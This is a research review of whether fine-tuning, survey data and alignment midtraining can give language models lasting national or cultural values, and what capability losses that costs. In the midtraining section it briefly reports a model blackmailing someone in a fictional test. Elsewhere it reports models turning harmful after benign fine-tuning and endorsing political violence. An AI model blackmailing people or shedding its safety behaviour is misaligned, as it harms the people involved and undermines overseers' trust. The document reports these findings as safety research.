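Survey answers are attractive as training data because they already exist for many countries. But a typical answer is a number or a letter, and a model can learn to produce the right ones without changing its behaviour on other tasks. Nie and colleagues, for example, found that changes in survey ratings carried over only partly to moral judgements.

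Adilazuarda and colleagues looked for such a carry-over in a different task, deciding whether a text is offensive in a particular culture. If training on Korean survey data gives a model a Korean outlook, that model should judge Korean texts better than models trained on data from other countries. They did not find this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Survey training cut the share of unusable answers from 21.2% to 10.8%, but the average score fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The training apparently made the models better at answering in the required form without improving their judgement of offence.

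To summarize how well each model fits its own culture, the researchers use the score

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

where M_{j,i} is the result of the model adapted to culture j on texts from culture i, and n is the number of cultures, here ten. D is 1 if every culture's own model does best on its texts. Llama's D was 0.76 after survey training and 0.89 when the data also included short stories about local norms. The same addition raised D by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen.

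However, a high D doesn't show that the models have distinct outlooks, because ten identical models would tie for best on every culture and also get a perfect 1. A low D does show that local models often aren't the best at judging local texts.

Training on conversations might work better than training on survey answers because conversations show people acting on their values. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B play both characters in everyday social situations adapted to different cultures, and trained smaller models on the dialogues. They then compared the models' answers to 44 World Values Survey questions with those of real respondents in five countries. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so its answers moved closer to the respondents' even though it hadn't trained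 on survey answers. But the divergence barely changed for Mistral 7B (0.608 to 0.603) and got slightly worse for Qwen2.5 7B (0.482 to 0.488).

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a more encouraging result when it gave Gemini 3 Flash new traits in two steps. The team first trained the model on documents describing Gemini as having those traits, then on example chats in which Gemini displayed them. Training on the chats was effective, and the model also showed the traits in situations unlike those in the training data.

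These results make it plausible that survey data are part of the problem, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for a weak signal. A proper test would be to tune one copy of a model on survey answers and another on conversations expressing the same values, then give both copies a task that resembles neither kind of training data.

The tests may also cause some of the apparent failures. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tried to place AceGPT-7B, an Arabic model, on a map of cultural values but couldn't get a usable position from its answers. The paper attributes the Western lean in such tests more to how researchers give models a ten-question survey than to the training data.

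### One answer for a whole country

Survey tuning can improve a model's average match with a population and still leave it with one answer for nearly everyone. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then had the models answer as particular people, giving each person's country, age, sex, education and social class. Agreement with the real respondents rose in all six models, by as much as 11.9 points out of 100, but the variety of answers collapsed:

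| Measure | People | Models before tuning | Models after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers from different countries (0 to 100) | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| Different answers used per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Share of answers matching the most common human one | 50% | 39% to 42% | 48% to 58% |

The single answer that a tuned model repeated was not always the most common human answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time.

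The first measure compares people from different countries, so it shows only that differences between countries shrank. But a model that gives barely more than one distinct answer per question can't reflect differences between young and old Nigerians, so the study also indirectly supports the worry about differences within a country.

Common ways of scoring models encourage them to give only the most popular answer. Suppose that half of a country's people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and that a model can't predict someone's choice from their age or education. If it gives the three answers in those proportions, it will match a given person 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). If it always answers A, it will match 50% of the time. A developer who picks the model with the highest match rate will therefore pick the one that never gives the answers chosen by the other half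 of the population.

Zhang and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, which is that fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a small part of the network. They found that tuned models mostly used different neurons than before to answer the survey questions, but they don't claim this proves the mechanism. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning may behave differently.

Correcting a model for a few groups can shift the worst mismatch to other groups. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared the answers of the Polish model Bielik 11B with survey answers from groups in three countries. They tuned it on fewer than 1,200 examples for the five groups it represented worst, which took less than 15 minutes on one chip. The model's overall mismatch fell by 16.8%, and it represented all five groups better. But elderly Chinese people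 replaced elderly Americans as the worst-represented groups.

### A larger shift in Chinese and Western models

Post-training by a model's original developer can have a much stronger effect. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. The researchers gave the models short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had them choose which side had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and based their main results on 31 scenarios where the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

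In six of the seven pairs, the chat version moved towards the side of its developer's home region. For the Western models, this means they moved against China, not necessarily towards their own country. Three of the Chinese models moved towards China, while Yi, from 01.AI, moved slightly away.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B changed most, from −0.15 to +2.91 in log-odds of favouring China. Log-odds convert to ordinary odds as follows:

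$$e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86 \qquad e^{2.91} \approx 18.4$$

The base model slightly favoured the other country, with odds of 0.86 to 1 for China (a probability of 46%). The chat model favoured China by about 18 to 1 (95%). Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's odds, which are about 21 times the base model's.

The preference extended to invented countries, among which Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. When asked who had acted more justifiably, Qwen favoured China by about 22 to 1, but this fell to about 4 to 1 when it was told to be as neutral as possible.

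Even so, some of this change was shallow. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its preference dropped to +0.84, or 2.3 to 1, and its final choices split almost evenly.

The pattern across companies is also uncertain. If each of the seven models were equally likely to move toward or away from its home side, six or more would move in the same direction about one time in eight. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, while the others finished near neutral or below it. The base models may also have had preferences that this kind of question didn't reveal.

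A model can side with China in a dispute without sharing the values of Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three models on survey questions, including Qwen3-4B, a later and smaller Qwen model. The worst match between any model and any country was between Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents. A government that wants a model to reflect its citizens' views on family or religion can't assume that a patriotic model will do so.

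Bladon and Bent could not identify which part of post-training caused the shifts, because the companies don't publish enough about their data and methods. Alibaba may have trained Qwen to prefer China on purpose, or the preference may have been a side effect of training for something else. The study didn't measure capability, and comparing Qwen's capability before and after post-training wouldn't isolate the effect of the shift, because the same post-training also taught Qwen to follow instructions.

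## Does lasting value change need training heavy enough to cause forgetting?

Lasting value change probably doesn't need training heavy enough to cause serious forgetting, but there is a reasonable argument that it does. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens and value tuning often uses only a few million, so later training may easily return a model to its earlier views. A state that wants its values to last would then have to train the model on far more text, and the model might lose capability much as it does when it is trained on a new language.

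### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, provide the best theoretical support for this view. They start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it, and reason as follows:

1. A computer can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text.
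2. A dataset can be drawn as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, weighted by how often the texts take it. A model of limited size can learn this tree only down to a certain depth.
3. When a model compresses several datasets together, the weight of each branch is an average in which larger datasets count for more:

$$p^{D} = \frac{\sum_i p^{D_i}\,|D_i|}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Here p with the superscript D_i is the branch's weight in dataset i, and |D_i| is the size of that dataset.

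4. The model therefore gains most by compressing the largest dataset well. An improvement of 0.01 bits per token saves 10 billion bits on a trillion tokens, but only 10,000 bits on a million.
5. If developers then add a little new data, the model compresses all the older data less well, but the smaller dataset suffers far more:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\Big(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\Big) \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

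D₁ is the pretraining data and D₂ is the alignment data. γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses each, l is the amount of new data relative to D₂, and Θ means "roughly proportional to". If the pretraining data are 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 100,000 times as fast.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the alignment data as the weaker spring. The same force stretches the weaker spring much further.

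The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for each dataset, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation. The theorem also describes a model that compresses all the data together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Developers train on one dataset after another, and experiments show that the order matters a great deal.

### Experiments on the return to pretrained behaviour

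Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three equal parts of a dataset in turn, saving a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training loss was lower when later checkpoints learned from earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This evidence is limited because the two directions use different answers, and those of the earlier checkpoints may simply be easier to predict.

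In a more direct experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions. The models trained on the largest number of positive or safe examples did best at first, but got worse fastest when the opposing training began and ended up below the others. The decline then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the models were back near their pretrained behaviour.

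This pull grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, larger models fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern when its pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. If the trend continues, values will be hardest to fix in the models that governments most want to use. But the largest of these models is small by current standards, and we can't safely assume that the trend holds for a model a hundred times its size.

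The experiments show that a few hundred opposing examples can undo much of the effect of several thousand, but they don't show that more tuning data would make a change last. The models with the most tuning data lost the effects of that tuning fastest, although the theorem implies that the effects of a larger alignment dataset should be harder to undo. Because the later training deliberately opposed the earlier training, the models may just have been learning what the new examples taught. Training on neutral text would better test whether models return to their pretrained behaviour by themselves.

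### What the pull means for national values

Positive film reviews and safe answers are poor proxies for a country's views on marriage or religion. The direction in which a model is pulled also depends on its pretraining text. If that text includes plenty of writing by people who share a state's values, a model that returns towards it may lose little of those values.

The pull back toward pretrained behaviour could even help a state that starts with a foreign chat model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families on a scale built from US election surveys. The tuned versions were much further left than the base versions, at about −2.75 on the 2022 scale, where strong Democrats average −3.06. The paper concludes that instruction tuning, not pretraining, produced the partisan positions. Further training that returned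 these models to their pretrained behaviour would therefore also remove some of the foreign developer's opinions.

Contested opinions may also last reasonably well as long as nobody trains against them. The stances of Bhatia and colleagues' models mostly survived preference tuning on pairs of responses that rarely took opposite sides. Much of the training a developer would do later, such as on mathematics or code, doesn't take sides either.

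### Training on large sets of value documents

A state could still try to outweigh pretraining with a large body of documents that express its values. Several AI labs and research groups have tried something similar, often called alignment midtraining. They train a model on articles, stories and reports about the desired behaviour, usually after most of pretraining and before instruction tuning. Most of these documents describe how an AI should behave, so this work tests the method but not its use for national values.

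Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, got the most durable result. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs face a high-stakes choice and behave well. This base model chose the harmful option in 9% of test questions, compared with 45% for a model trained without those documents. Both models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. Afterwards, when a prompt asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the synthetic documents chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model.

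Training on the documents only after pretraining produced most of this effect. Tice and colleagues also trained a finished base model on 500 million tokens of the documents, with an equal amount of replay. After instruction tuning and DPO, this model chose the harmful option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on eleven times as many document tokens throughout its training.

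OpenAI then used documents from the same collection on a model about the size of its o4-mini, and the effect mostly disappeared. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), one copy of the model trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. Both then had reasoning training in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. They still differed a little on questions like those in the documents, but they scored about the same on most conversation tests. When tested as agents, they did no better on average than a model trained on neither set.

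Anthropic had more success with documents about the principles it wants its Claude models to follow, along with stories about AIs behaving admirably. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that a large set of these reduced the rate at which a model blackmailed someone in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI's reasoning training didn't do this, which may explain part of the difference.

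In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show that a small number of conflicting examples later in training can override a large set of documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, followed by ordinary instruction tuning. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew.

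When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. With 2% opposing examples, this fell to 46%.

The model that had stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as readily as before. Its values had changed only shallowly despite fairly heavy training, so training volume alone is clearly not enough to produce deeper change. Across document sets of up to a billion tokens, the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than the number of documents did. Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and mostly ran each version once, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real models.

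Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals*) found that the effect can also fade without any opposing examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 documents that favour compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers. After both copies were trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the document-trained copy's score on a test of moral reasoning about animals fell from 76.8% to 52.2%, while the other copy's rose from 40.4% to 51.7%.

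The documents' original advantage may have come partly from their length, since they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers. The gap also closed because the question-and-answer model improved while the document model declined. These results show that the documents lost much of their effect, but they aren't a clean test of which format's effect lasts longer.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, come closest to testing the effect of a state's own text. They gave an open-weight model additional pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a later study of state media, this made models more favourable towards the Chinese government. So continued pretraining on local text can change a model's political stance if the text takes a consistent stance.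 The developers of the Indian models, by contrast, relied heavily on translated instructions. Approval of a government is only one narrow kind of value, and a change in it doesn't show that a model has adopted a population's views on family or faith.

### What the document sets cost in capability

Heavier value training has so far caused modest losses, where researchers have measured them:

| Study | Value documents | Change in capability |
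|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout pretraining | 5.5 billion tokens | average of seven tests fell from 49% to 45% |
| Tice and colleagues, after pretraining | 500 million tokens | average fell from 49% to 47% |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens | no significant difference in science or programming |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | about 5 million tokens | no significant difference on a common-sense test |

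Tice and colleagues report larger changes on some tests than on average. They describe MMLU scores as largely consistent, but the score fell from 53% to 47% in the version trained on the documents only after pretraining. In the version trained on them throughout, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

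These losses look small compared with those from language training on similar amounts of text. Yamaguchi and colleagues' models lost about a fifth of their English scores after only 200 million tokens of a new language. OpenAI used more text than that without replay and found no significant loss. OpenAI's documents were in English, and later instruction or reasoning training could repair damage to the way the model answered.

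This comparison involves different models and tests, so it can't show how much each factor contributed. But it does show that value training on hundreds of millions of tokens doesn't have to damage a model as much as learning a language does. Replay and freezing selected weights could reduce the loss further, although researchers have tested them mainly on language training and other subjects, not on national values.

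The claim that more training data makes values last is the weaker part of the argument for heavy training. Tice and colleagues used by far the most documents and got a lasting effect, but their smaller set did almost as well. Baines and colleagues used 164 examples to reverse the effect of training on 190 million tokens. The data a developer trains on afterwards seems to matter at least as much as the number of documents.

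### Making a small amount of data go further

Better examples can sometimes replace a much larger dataset. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 85 million tokens of situations that closely resembled its tests of harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues then achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Training on the smaller set also gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The answers in these conversations explained the reasons for acting well. Having Claude rewrite them to match its principles made the biggest difference, and without that step the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 times as high.

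The way training answers are written can also affect how well a value change lasts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tuned models to handle harmful requests safely and then trained them on 10,000 harmless instructions. The models stayed safest when the safety-training answers analysed why a request was harmful instead of simply refusing it. An instruction-tuned model wrote those analyses itself, so they were probably closer to its usual way of answering than a stock refusal. For national values, the equivalent might be an answer that explains why many people in a country expect adult children to care for their parents, rather than one that only states the rule.

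Small datasets can also produce broad changes. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning questions and answers about economics. Its answers shifted in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while its GSM8K score stayed within one percentage point of the original. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed in general data, though this doesn't show that it would survive later training.

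For a government, that breadth is a risk as well as an advantage. Some of Graham and colleagues' models gave answers much more extreme than their training data, including endorsements of political violence or links between race and IQ. A ministry that tunes a model to respect traditional families could also change the opinions in the model's answers on subjects the ministry never considered. Capability tests wouldn't reveal this, so the ministry would also need to test for opinions on topics outside the training data.

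### The order of training

The two costs do interact when a project adds a language to a model that someone has already aligned. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, gave an early demonstration. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B Chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
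| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| Truthfulness in English | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Toxicity in English | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Toxicity in Chinese | 0.22 | 5.74 |
| Chinese replies to Chinese prompts | 0.95% | 83.5% |

The model kept its knowledge but lost some of its alignment, and a project that checked only MMLU would have missed this. It was still far less toxic than the original base model, which scored 24.80 in Chinese.

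Some of the increase in Chinese toxicity may not be forgetting. Before the extra training, the chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, so its low toxicity score was probably weak evidence of how it behaved when it wrote Chinese. Li and Lee found that the versions that answered in Chinese most often tended to be the most toxic. With LoRA at a low learning rate, the model answered in Chinese only 29% of the time, and toxicity rose only to 0.79. At ten times that learning rate, the figures were 91% and 7.97.

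Newer models have the same weakness, and even a tiny amount of harmless data can expose it. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. Training all the weights of Qwen3 1.7B on 100 randomly chosen mathematics problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama 3.2 3B's score rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. Llama's score rose more with other data, to 1.76 after training on 100 randomly chosen general instructions and to 3.70 after training on 100 that the researchers selected for their similarity to harmful data.

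Springer and colleagues explain the damage through the shape of the loss. A model's safety depends heavily on a few directions of change in its weights, and training on mathematics may at first avoid those directions almost completely. But the direction of training changes as the weights move, and it can gradually turn towards the sensitive ones. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in those directions grows with the square of training time t, and the harm grows with the square of that distance:

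$$\text{distance} \propto \gamma t^2 \qquad \text{harm} \propto \lambda(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

Here γ is how strongly the new task turns training towards the sensitive directions, and λ is how sensitive safety is to movement along them. Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time would multiply the harm by 16. The law gives a lower bound on harm early in training and assumes the model starts out perfectly aligned. The experiments support the idea that safety depends on a few directions, but they don't directly test the fourth-power law.

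Developers should teach the model the language first and the values afterwards. Any later training on mathematics or instructions should include some of the value data, because that training could otherwise weaken the values the model has learned. Developers should also search general instruction data for examples that contradict the intended values. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a 2% share of such examples was enough to change the model's behavior.

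The order of training may also explain some of the disagreement about how long the effects of value documents last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded because they trained a model that was already instruction-tuned, while Tice and colleagues started with a base model. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh also report that the effect faded in one experiment that began with a base model. A clear answer would require comparing the same model trained on the same documents before instruction tuning and after it.

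### Values in a language the model barely speaks

A model that is weak in the local language may be unable to express a value in that language, even if tuning has changed its answers in English. Before language training, Li and Lee's chat model would almost certainly have replied in English to a Taiwanese user who asked about family duty in Chinese. After the training, it answered in Chinese but often repeated itself, and the share of repeated four-token sequences for Chinese prompts rose from 10% to 55%. A researcher surveying the model in Chinese could easily mistake either problem for a failure to learn the value.

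Some projects will therefore have to pay for language adaptation before value tuning can be useful to local people. This links the two costs in a budget, but it doesn't mean value tuning causes the forgetting. The link matters less for languages that current models already handle well. The claim that language adaptation has to come first is an inference from how the model wrote, since Li and Lee didn't tune it towards any national values. To test it, researchers could give the same value tuning to several checkpoints from one language-training run and compare the opinions in their output in both languages.

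### When values need to survive later training

Durability matters less when the developer controls the model that people use. Conversations with a model on a government's own servers don't change its weights, so they can't change its values. Only further training could do that, and the government can then repeat the value tuning and test the result before release. This follows from how such models work, not from the experiments.

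Repeating the tuning also takes little compute, as Nie and colleagues' short runs on a single chip showed. Each round could slightly reduce the model's capability, and the losses might build up if a project kept tuning the same model. A project can avoid most of that risk by saving a copy from before value tuning, adding new skills to that copy, and then tuning its values once.

Controlling a model's weights doesn't protect it from users who try to argue it out of its values. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios produced improvements that persisted under adversarial pressure. They trained for generally beneficial behaviour, so it is still unknown whether contested national values would hold up as well.

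If a government publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model. Heavier value training might make that slightly harder, but the experiments give little reason to think it would stop a determined person with a few hundred training examples. Even a government that keeps its weights private will probably want to move to a better starting model every year or two, and it will then have to redo the value tuning however well the old values lasted.
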